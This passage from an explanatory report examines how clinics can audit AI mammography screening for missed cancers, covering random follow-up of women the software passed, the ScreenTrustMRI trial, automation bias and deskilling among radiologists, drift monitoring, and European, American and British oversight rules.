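Another problem is that the clinic biopsied the people the machine flagged but waited to see whether symptoms appeared in the people the machine passed. De Groot and colleagues call this differential verification. A biopsy can find a slow cancer that would have caused no symptoms for ten years, so flagging such a cancer is counted as correct, but passing one is not counted as an error.

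De Groot and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple test for a broken elbow, in which the doctor asks the patient to straighten the arm. Patients who couldn't do it had an X-ray, and the researchers telephoned the others 7 to 10 days later. But 181 patients who could straighten the arm had an X-ray against the study's rules. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to correct the results, the chance that a patient who passed the test had no fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. The telephone calls had evidently missed some fractures, although the correction may overstate how many if doctors X-rayed those 181 patients because they looked worse than the rest.

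De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each way of establishing whether someone has the disease. For a screening machine, that would mean reporting one figure based on biopsies and another based on later diagnoses, without combining them.

A blind second reading is much faster. A radiologist who doesn't know the machine's score reads a random sample of the images it cleared. Hiding the score matters because seeing the machine's output made the readers in Taib's experiment overlook more of the cancers it had missed.

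But a second reading can't establish who has cancer, so it is best used to choose whom to examine further. If the supervisor in the running example, with her specificity of 85%, read all 8,920 passed images blind, she would flag about 1,340 healthy people and at most 10 with cancer. Somebody would have to examine all of them further to find out who had cancer. And because she and the machine tend to miss the same cancers, a reassuring result from her would be weak evidence.

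Later screens find some of the slow-growing cancers that a registry would not yet contain. When a later screen finds cancer, specialists can look at the woman's previous image and judge whether the cancer was already visible. This takes two or three years in Europe, and it leaves out people who don't return.

### Looking again with MRI

Added imaging avoids the wait. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows many breast cancers that are invisible on a mammogram, and ultrasound shows some. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a Japanese trial in which mammography had a sensitivity of 77% alone and 91% with ultrasound.

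ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial whose main results appeared in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026, used MRI to re-examine women whom radiologists had just cleared. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that software examined the normal mammograms of 59,810 women and rated 4,555 (7.6%) as at high risk of a hidden cancer. The software's score combined estimates of how likely a woman was to develop cancer within five years, how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and how suspicious the image looked.

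The researchers invited the high-risk women to take part and randomly assigned the 1,315 who agreed to either an offer of MRI or ordinary screening only. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) report the early results in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Of the 663 women assigned to MRI, 559 had one, and 36 of those had cancer. The rate was 64 per 1,000 among women whose mammograms radiologists had called normal. An earlier Dutch trial, which chose women for MRI because they had extremely dense breasts, found cancer in 16.5 per 1,000.

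The researchers then followed both groups for 27 months and counted delayed detections, meaning cancers that appeared between screens, were invasive and larger than 15 millimetres, or had reached the lymph nodes. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports 26.1 delayed detections per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. The groups were small, so these rates represent about 17 women and 3 women, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

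The two sets of results also show how much the count of missed cancers depends on the method. MRI found cancer in 54 of every 1,000 women assigned to it, but it prevented only about 21 delayed detections per 1,000. Most of the cancers it found would therefore not have led to a delayed detection within 27 months. They might have been found at the next screen while still small, stayed hidden for longer, or never caused harm. A clinic that used interval cancers to count its misses would have included few of them.

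It is hard to say how many of the extra cancers needed to be found. *Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* (2025), a British trial of added imaging for women with dense breasts, also did not estimate how many of the cancers it found were harmless. Strand's team say they need longer follow-up to learn whether earlier detection saves lives.

ScreenTrustMRI is strong evidence about what radiologists and mammograms miss, but it audits the software only among women with high scores. Women with low scores had no MRI, so the trial could not reveal the cancers that the software had missed.

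The follow-up suggests that many cancers were detected late among women whom the software rated as low risk. The rate was low, at just under 3 per 1,000, but it applies to about 55,000 women and so comes to around 160 cases. At the rate in the group without MRI, the 4,555 high-risk women would have had about 120. The comparison is rough because only a third of the invited women took part, and they may have differed from the others. Even so, more than half of the delayed cancers were probably among the women rated as low risk.

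To audit women in the low-risk group directly, researchers would have to offer MRI to a random sample of them. In the high-risk group, MRI found about two and a half cancers for each delayed detection without it. If the same ratio held in the low-risk group, researchers would need about 1,400 scans to find ten cancers there, compared with about 155 in the high-risk group.

### Learning from past biopsies

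Developers face the same gap when they train a machine on old cases with recorded answers, called labels. Often the only reliable label is a biopsy result, which is available only if a doctor chose to order the biopsy. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A machine trained on such records can learn to miss the same kinds of cases that the doctors missed.

Suppose 1,000 women have a dense shadow on their mammogram and another 1,000 have a faint distortion, and 5% of each group have cancer. Doctors find the shadows more alarming, so they biopsy 90% of the women with a shadow and 40% of those with a distortion. They find 45 cancers in the first group and 20 in the second. If a developer counts everyone without a biopsy as healthy, a shadow appears to carry a 4.5% risk and a distortion only 2%. A machine set to flag risks above 3% will then flag every shadow and pass every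 distortion.

Now suppose the doctors come to trust the machine and halve their biopsies of distortions each time the developer retrains it on their latest records:

| Round | Cancers found with a shadow | Cancers found with a distortion | Machine's apparent sensitivity | Machine's true sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 20 | 69% | 50% |
| 2 | 45 | 10 | 82% | 50% |
| 3 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 50% |

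The machine seems to get better in every round, while the clinic finds fewer cancers. Each round of records also makes distortions look safer, so retraining makes the error worse. Late diagnoses could stop this, but only if somebody linked them to the earlier images.

The developer could train the machine only on women who had a biopsy. In this example, both signs would then correctly show a 5% risk, because the doctors chose whom to biopsy at random within each group. Real doctors tend to choose the women who worry them most, for reasons that may not be in the records. This fix depends on the same assumption as Begg and Greenes's correction.

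Another approach compares doctors who order biopsies readily with doctors who order fewer. If the duty roster determines which doctor a woman sees, different doctors' patients should be much alike. Suppose two doctors each see 5,000 women whom the machine has cleared. One biopsies 50 of them and finds 2 cancers, and the other biopsies 250 and finds 4. The second doctor's 200 extra biopsies found 2 extra cancers, so the borderline women, whom only the second doctor would biopsy, have about a 1% chance of cancer.

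This costs nothing, but it provides no information about the 4,750 women whom even the doctor more willing to order biopsies did not biopsy. It also assumes that the two doctors are equally skilled. If one doctor orders more biopsies because she is worse at choosing whom to biopsy, her extra biopsies will find few cancers and make the borderline women seem less likely to have cancer than they are. With numbers this small, chance could easily produce the same result, so researchers would need records from many doctors.

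Developers can also replace the missing biopsies with the opinions of several experts, as Agarwal and colleagues did for chest X-rays. This produces a label for everyone, and averaging the opinions removes individual slips, though not mistakes that the whole profession makes. For example, if every expert has learned to dismiss faint distortions, a panel will label them harmless even when they aren't.

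A random audit does not have this weakness, because neither the machine nor the doctors choose who is in it. By the third round of the example, 900 women with a distortion have had no biopsy, and 45 of them have cancer. A random tenth of these women would include at least one of the cancers 99% of the time, and four or five on average. That would be enough to show that a distortion is about as dangerous as a shadow. This audit can be much smaller than the earlier ones because cancer is fairly common in the group it samples, but somebody must first have suspected that group.

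### When a random extra test is ethical

Matching records against a registry or rereading old images raises few ethical difficulties because neither exposes anyone to physical harm, though patients' privacy still needs protection. An extra test raises more, because the clinic would be testing people partly for the benefit of others.

De Groot and colleagues give angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels after an injection of dye, as an example in which the risk is too great. It is still considered the best way to detect a clot in the lung, but it is invasive and can cause serious complications, so doctors regard it as unethical for patients whose other results make a clot unlikely. Cronin and Vickers conclude more generally that the answer depends on how common the disease is and how invasive the test is.

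The action threshold can be used to compare an audit's harms and benefits for the people in it. With a threshold of 1.5%, as in the earlier examples, one missed cancer is as bad as about 66 needless biopsies. Randomly biopsying people the machine passed would mean 891 needless biopsies for each cancer found, so the audit would do those in it about 13 times as much harm as good. Only the benefit to later patients could justify that, and the people in the audit would have to know this and agree to it.

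A person close to the threshold, with a 1.2% chance of cancer, has nearly as much to gain from a biopsy as to lose. The expected net harm is about a fifth of that from biopsying someone who is certainly healthy, compared with more than nine tenths for an average person whom the machine passed. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold therefore reduces the expected harm to people in the audit and finds more of the machine's misses.

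MRI lets most people, but not all, avoid a biopsy. In ScreenTrustMRI, 95 of the 559 scans looked suspicious enough for further tests. Of those 95 women, 59 had no confirmed cancer, which was about 11% of all the scanned women without a cancer diagnosis. Auditors who used MRI on 1,000 of the people the machine passed in the running example could expect about 110 false alarms and one cancer. Some of the false alarms would be hard to resolve. In the trial, doctors could not biopsy 24 of the suspicious findings, mostly because they couldn't locate them with ultrasound, so they scheduled repeat scans over two years.

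ScreenTrustMRI was easier to justify than such an audit because the women in it had a good chance of benefiting. They had agreed to take part, and those who did not get an MRI still had their usual screening. Drawing lots is also a fair way to share a scarce test that a clinic can't offer to everyone who might benefit. Now that the results are known, researchers would find it harder to defend another trial that withheld MRI from half of such women. An MRI is difficult to justify for women with low scores, who would probably benefit little even though the clinic would learn a good deal about the machine.

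## Running continual review in a clinic

Continual review is mostly record-keeping. A clinic has to record the machine's and the supervisor's assessments of every woman it screened, including the women nobody followed up, and then find out whether a small random share of them had the condition. It can limit extra tests, which are the hardest part to justify, to a few hundred women.

Few clinics seem to work this way. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, describes monitoring of radiology AI as frequently "manual, reactive, and ad hoc". Clinics depend on informal comments from users, occasional audits and reports of harm.

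Suppose a large programme screens 10,000 women each quarter, 100 of whom have cancer, and uses the better machine from the running example. The programme's supervisors on their own have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, as before.

### Recording the supervisor's opinion first

The supervisor reads each mammogram without the machine's advice and enters "flag" or "pass". She then sees the advice and makes her final decision. The software stores both answers along with the risk score, the machine's version number and the scanner. Without the first answer, nobody could tell whether she agreed with the machine or gave way to it.

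Recording the radiologist's answer before showing the machine's advice is useful mainly as a measurement, because reading first hardly reduced the influence of wrong advice in Pesapane's experiment. If each entry takes five seconds, the programme spends 14 hours a quarter on it. Hiding the score at first also departs from the workflow tested in the MASAI trial, in which radiologists saw it from the start. A clinic that wants to keep that workflow for most women could hide the advice at first for a random tenth of them, but its figures would be less precise.

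Clinics usually want a reason for every override, but if doctors don't also have to give a reason for agreeing, overriding is harder than agreeing. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes an AI tool that flags a cyst on a thyroid scan as highly suspicious, though the doctor sees that it is harmless. Accepting the flag could lead to needless care. Overriding it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and the doctor may be liable if the tool was right.

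A fairer rule is to ask for a reason whenever the first reading and the machine disagree, whichever one the supervisor follows. In the example, this happens 2,204 times a quarter, which takes about six hours at ten seconds each. A short menu would be enough, with choices such as "I had overlooked something" and "I trusted the machine".

Even a carefully kept log can give a misleading picture of how radiologists use an algorithm. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of the AI* how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms it developed itself. For four of them, radiologists click to accept a result, send it for correction or reject it. One week, clicks for one algorithm rose sharply because a new user had been clicking on results they didn't need. Radiologists can also use a result without clicking.

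### One quarter's figures

The programme sorts all 10,000 women by the two opinions and the final decision, then draws an audit sample from each group that had no biopsy.

| First reading and advice | Final decision | Women | Cancers found by biopsy | Women audited | Cancers found by audit | Estimated cancers in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | Biopsy | 221 | 72 | – | – | 72 |
| Only the machine flags | Biopsy | 759 | 16 | – | – | 16 |
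| Only the machine flags | No biopsy (override) | 100 | – | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the supervisor flags | No biopsy | 1,345 | – | 269 | 2 | 10 |
| Both pass | No biopsy | 7,575 | – | 303 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 88 | 622 | 3 | 100 |

The audit covers half of the overrides, a fifth of the women whom only the supervisor flagged and a twenty-fifth of those whom both passed. The clinic offers an MRI scan to women in the first two samples. For the last sample, a second radiologist rereads the mammograms without knowing the score, and only the women she flags are offered a scan. If every woman offered a scan accepts, there will be about 364 scans, and at the rate in ScreenTrustMRI about 40 of them would be false alarms. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that the audit finds every cancer in the women it covers.

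Judged on biopsies alone, the machine has found all 88 known cancers. With the audit, its estimated sensitivity is 90 out of 100. In the same table, the supervisors' sensitivity before they saw the advice is 82 out of 100.

The programme can also check whether its supervisors were right when they settled disagreements with the machine. About 0.7% of the women whom only the supervisor flagged had cancer, which is below the action threshold of 1.5%, so accepting the machine's all-clear was right. The decisions to override the machine's flags seem less sound, because one of the 50 women cleared this way had cancer. That gives an estimated rate of 2%, which is above the threshold, but with so few women the true rate could be anything up to about 11%.

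AuntMinnieEurope's *What's the follow-up when radiologists reject AI findings?* (2026) reports that a speaker at a European radiology congress asked how much follow-up is reasonable after a radiologist clicks "reject AI". In this example, quite a lot is reasonable, because there are only 100 women whose AI findings were rejected, and their average risk is high enough that a scan is in their own interest.

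The programme learns much less from the sample of women whom both passed. Two cancers are hidden among those 7,575 women, and 92% of the time the sample includes neither. The sample is meant to detect a large rise in missed cancers. If 40 were hidden in that group, it would include at least one four times out of five, though the second radiologist would still have to spot it.

One quarter is too short to judge the machine's sensitivity. One fewer cancer among the 269 audited women would have raised the estimate to 95%, and one more would have lowered it to 86%. Even after a year, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from roughly 83% to 99%.

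When registry results arrive, the programme should put them in a separate column and match them to the software version that examined each woman.

#### When agreement counts as truth

Many audits skip the sampling and compare the machine's results with the radiologist's report. The Royal College of Radiologists gives British hospitals a worked example, for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, in its guidance *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). In the simpler version, auditors check only the X-rays that the machine flagged, so they can calculate its positive predictive value but not how many cases it missed. In the fuller version, they count a case as a true negative if both the machine and the report find nothing wrong.

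The fuller version, applied to the table, gives very different figures for the machine's sensitivity depending on when the supervisor writes her report. If she writes it after seeing the advice, the calculation finds no misses and a sensitivity of 100%, because she accepted every all-clear the machine gave. If the auditors use her first reading instead, and experts correctly settle every disagreement, the sensitivity is 90 out of 98, or 92%. That is close to the true figure, and the guidance recommends expert review of disagreements. The gap between the calculated and true figures would be wider in practice, since people and machines tend to miss the same cancers.

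### Returning the figures to each supervisor

If five supervisors share the work, each reads 2,000 mammograms a quarter, of which 20 show cancer. A supervisor with a true sensitivity of 80% would flag 16 of them on average, but could easily flag 13 or 19 by chance. Ranking supervisors on quarterly sensitivity would therefore be unfair. Supervisors can learn more from reviewing individual disagreements whose outcome is now known, particularly since summary scores alone helped the radiologists in Chen's prostate experiment so little.

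Vara, the vendor whose software the German PRAIM study used, says in *The Difference is in the Data* that it already does something like this. According to Vara, its staff meet with each radiologist once a quarter. They review how often the radiologist overruled the machine, how often the safety net helped and how often the radiologist dismissed it, and compare these figures with biopsy results. They also go through cases of disagreement together.

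Vara gives no figures on whether the sessions improve radiologists' readings. If a radiologist dismisses an alarm and no biopsy follows, biopsy results can't show whether the dismissal was right. The company says it has a link to the cancer registry, which could supply some of those outcomes later. A hospital might still prefer someone other than Vara to lead the discussion of overrides, since a vendor has an interest in how often customers follow its product's recommendations.

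### Deciding in advance when to stop

A programme should set its limits before it sees the results, because a bad quarter is easy to explain away afterwards. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, a disagreement rate that rises from 3% to 8% over two audits could prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. The College also lists temporary suspension as a possible response to a fall in sensitivity.

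A disagreement rate reveals some faults clearly but is nearly useless for detecting others. In the running example, the first readings and the machine disagree about 22% of women. If the machine's specificity fell from 90% to 80%, that rate would rise to 29%, an obvious change. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 85%, the number of disagreements would rise only from 2,204 to 2,207, which would go unnoticed because chance alone moves the number by about 40 from quarter to quarter.

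The programme needs a fast rule for false alarms and a slow one for misses. The machine flags about 83 of 770 women in a normal week and very rarely more than 109, so a higher weekly count could trigger an immediate pause. This rule would have caught a fault described by the Royal College of Radiologists. A routine upgrade to a mammography system tripled the share of women an AI tool flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. Setting a new threshold for the upgraded system solved the problem.

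For misses, the programme has to choose where to put the burden of proof. Because the audit finds so few cancers, a programme that withdraws the machine only on proof that sensitivity has fallen below 85% will hardly ever act, while one that demands proof that sensitivity is still above 85% will often withdraw a good machine. A sensible compromise is to run a larger audit after a poor yearly estimate, perhaps shared with other clinics using the same version, before deciding on withdrawal.

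Data used for retraining must include the audited women and the registry cases, because retraining on biopsied women alone can entrench the machine's mistakes.

To withdraw the machine, a clinic also needs enough people to do the reading. If a clinic with MASAI's workflow returned to double reading, its radiologists would have 79% more readings to do. A programme that has already cut its staff may keep using a machine it doubts because it has no alternative.

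### Watching inputs and scores between outcomes

Because outcomes are often late or incomplete, as *Validation is not enough* notes, engineers have developed warning signs that don't need them.

*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that tracks whether the images going in and the results coming out stay stable over time. It also tracks how far the machine's predictions have moved from a baseline recorded when the hospital installed it. Staff then use the machine's uncertainty to help decide which cases to review first. The paper calls this "human-on-the-loop", one of several arrangements between having a human check every result and having no human involved.

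They measure the movement of predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares two sets of shares, here the baseline *P* and the current week *Q*, with their average *M*:

divergence = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

The divergence is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. In an example from the paper, a scanner receives a software update in week 6 and the divergence crosses its limit in week 7. Without waiting for biopsy results, the hospital pauses the algorithm and reverses part of the change in week 8, and the scores are back to normal by week 10.

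The method can't do the same for missed cancers. In the running example, the machine normally flags 10.8% of women. If its specificity fell to 80%, it would flag 20.7%, and the divergence calculated from the flagged and unflagged shares would be 0.0135. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, it would flag 10.4%, and the divergence would be only 0.00003. Chance variation in a week of 770 women produces about eight times that much. Tracking the whole range of scores would detect more than this split does, but cancers would still be only 1% of the data.

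The Mayo Clinic's experience shows that such monitoring mostly finds technical faults unrelated to accuracy. For two of its algorithms, the weekly number of runs dropped to zero. In one case, somebody had renamed a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the software. In the other, a change to the computer systems had cut the algorithm off, and the clinic retired it because another model could do the job. Both faults were worth finding quickly. Most of the 17 algorithms outline organs or process images, so the clinic's experience is a limited guide to screening.

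Warning systems themselves produce false alarms. The Mayo team uses control charts, which plot a measurement over time between an upper and a lower limit. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* explains that in this method, which comes from manufacturing, results inside the limits count as ordinary variation and results outside them need an explanation. With limits three standard deviations from the mean, a stable measurement crosses them about once in 370 readings. A hospital that tracked five measurements a week for each of 17 algorithms would get about 12 false alarms a year. That is manageable, but tighter limits would quickly produce enough false alarms to overwhelm the staff.

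Other methods work on one patient at a time. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that signals low confidence in a result while the radiologist is still looking at the case. This may help her decide when to look harder, but the monitor could fail to flag a cancer that the machine misses with high confidence.

### Can supervisors keep paying attention?

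Continual review may be less exhausting than it sounds, because supervisors have to log everything but don't have to study every case twice. Tiredness within a single batch of mammograms may also matter less than people expect. In 2016, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported a randomised trial of nearly 1.2 million English women. In one group, the second reader went through each batch in the opposite order from the first, so that the two readers would be freshest for different women. Readers found cancer in about 0.9% of women whether or not the order was reversed. The trial doesn't settle whether a long day or a long career of reading does harm.

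#### Rare cancers

The rarity of cancer is a more serious problem. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

Radiologists show the same effect. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

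When cancer is rare, the same faint shadow is less likely to be cancer, so a supervisor who weighs harms properly should demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman. Giving up the search early is harder to defend. The effect is likely to be worst where a machine has already sorted the cases, as in the low-risk group in MASAI. It also affects the audit, because a radiologist rereading 303 mammograms that two readers have passed has little reason to expect a cancer.

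#### A machine that is usually right

Supervisors may also search less carefully when the machine is nearly always right, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model how the tendency to follow advice could change with use, with judges and risk scores as their main example. In their models, a judge follows the advice more as she sees it more often, but less if it labels more people high-risk than she can deal with or if she sees it make mistakes.

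If supervisors behave like this, a clinic that measures reliance only in its first month, or only on a small share of cases, will misjudge reliance in its second year. This is a reason to repeat the measurement every quarter.

#### Fading skills

Two studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, had conflicting results on whether doctors' skills fade after they start using software that marks possible polyps on the live video. Sánchez describes one by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which looked only at colonoscopies done without the software at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, this fell to 22.4%.

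The fall is large, but the study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of it.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI software, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

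| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group became clearly better or worse at working alone. This is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

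Continual review lets a clinic check whether its own staff are losing their skills. The supervisor makes her first reading before she sees the machine's advice, so a fall in that reading's estimated sensitivity over several years would be a warning that her skills are fading. The first reading also gives her regular practice at working alone, provided she takes it seriously rather than just waiting for the machine's answer.

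### Planting cases with known answers

Airports face a similar problem, because hardly any bags contain a weapon. Their software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. A screening programme could plant old mammograms with known cancers in the same way, as Evans and colleagues did for their experiment.

With planted cases, a supervisor learns promptly when she has missed a cancer, which otherwise almost never happens. The clinic can also test her on the most dangerous cases by planting cancers that the machine is known to miss. If she catches 14 of 20 when working alone but only 8 of 20 when she sees the machine's all-clear, the clinic has found automation bias without waiting for cancer registry data.

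Planted cancers won't make cancer feel common. Ten a quarter would raise the prevalence in the example from 1% to 1.1%. Reaching 10% would take 1,000 a quarter, and the programme's supervisors would have 10% more mammograms to read. Short practice sessions may work better. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that brief bursts of searching with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold afterwards, when targets were rare and they got no feedback. That was a laboratory result, and radiologists who tried it might also recall more healthy women.

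Old cases also provide little evidence of how the machine performs on today's patients and scanners, so they can't replace the audit sample. The clinic should keep results from old cases out of the quarterly table. If the machine had missed half the planted cancers, a supervisor who counted them as part of her ordinary experience would badly underrate the machine. The software must also reliably remove every planted case before anyone writes to a patient.

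### Is a clinician in the loop a safeguard?

Toro-Tobon, writing in BMJ Future Health in May 2026, argues that "clinician in the loop" is a flawed solution that moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. American and European regulators and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. According to Toro-Tobon, these recommendations assume that clinicians already short of time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of systems they can't see into.

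In a *Lancet* viewpoint quoted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly conclude that such oversight is "symbolic rather than substantive", because time pressure and automation bias reduce it to a quick approval.

The evidence on missed cancers supports much of this. The British readers in Taib's experiment were experienced but still overlooked most of the cancers the machine had missed. But the argument against relying on the clinician alone is stronger than the argument against having one. In ScreenTrustCAD, a radiologist who could not see the machine's results caught most of its misses.

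Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four conditions for human judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its results, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Continual review directly supplies only the knowledge. It takes up some of the time doctors have, and hospital managers have to provide that time, the authority and the ability to intervene. Continual review also moves part of the burden away from the individual doctor, because the review programme becomes responsible for noticing when the machine gets worse.

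### What the rules require

None of the European, American or British rules described here explicitly requires anyone to check a sample of the people whom nobody followed up.

British law requires hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, and to record its current version. Manufacturers are legally responsible for monitoring their products after sale. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to audit results regularly against a reference standard "where possible", ideally pathology or the patient's final outcome. This professional guidance leaves the size and make-up of the sample to each hospital.

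*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British article about letting machines clear X-rays alone, goes further and suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the machine called normal. It warns that waiting for reports of harm is probably not enough, because hospitals report so few problems with medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concentrated on manufacturers. In draft guidance from January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, it said that manufacturers should "in general" have a plan to monitor performance after sale. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the agency still planned to issue a final version. The FDA has also asked for comments on how to monitor AI-enabled devices in real use, and RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical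 devices* lists monitoring triggers and human–AI interaction among the topics.

Manufacturers can get a plan for future software changes approved in advance and then make those changes without a new application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Clinics may therefore see more frequent updates, which makes the version number in the log more important. The separate federal rule on mammography requires active follow-up only of positive results.

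The European Union's AI Act goes furthest on human oversight, but its main duties are not yet in force. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most medical AI counts as high-risk because an outside body must assess it under the rules for medical devices. After this year's amendment, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Screening software will normally fall under the later date.

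From then on, the law will require manufacturers to design their systems so that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on manufacturers neglects the working conditions that also cause automation bias, and that a duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. The experiments partly support that worry, since knowing about a machine's weaknesses did little to change how people used it.

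Hospitals will have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to competent people with enough support, monitor the system according to the manufacturer's instructions and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If the instructions don't mention checking people the machine passed, a hospital could apparently comply without checking them. Hospitals must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits the logs' purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that deleted them after six months would no longer have the machine's scores when most interval cancers appeared.

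The European Commission's *Article 72* comes closest to requiring continual review. Manufacturers must "actively and systematically" collect data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, enough to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. A regulator could reasonably argue that nobody can judge this for a screening machine without some information about the cancers it misses, but the article includes no method for getting it. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for manufacturers' monitoring plans, and the template could include a random sample of unflagged cases.
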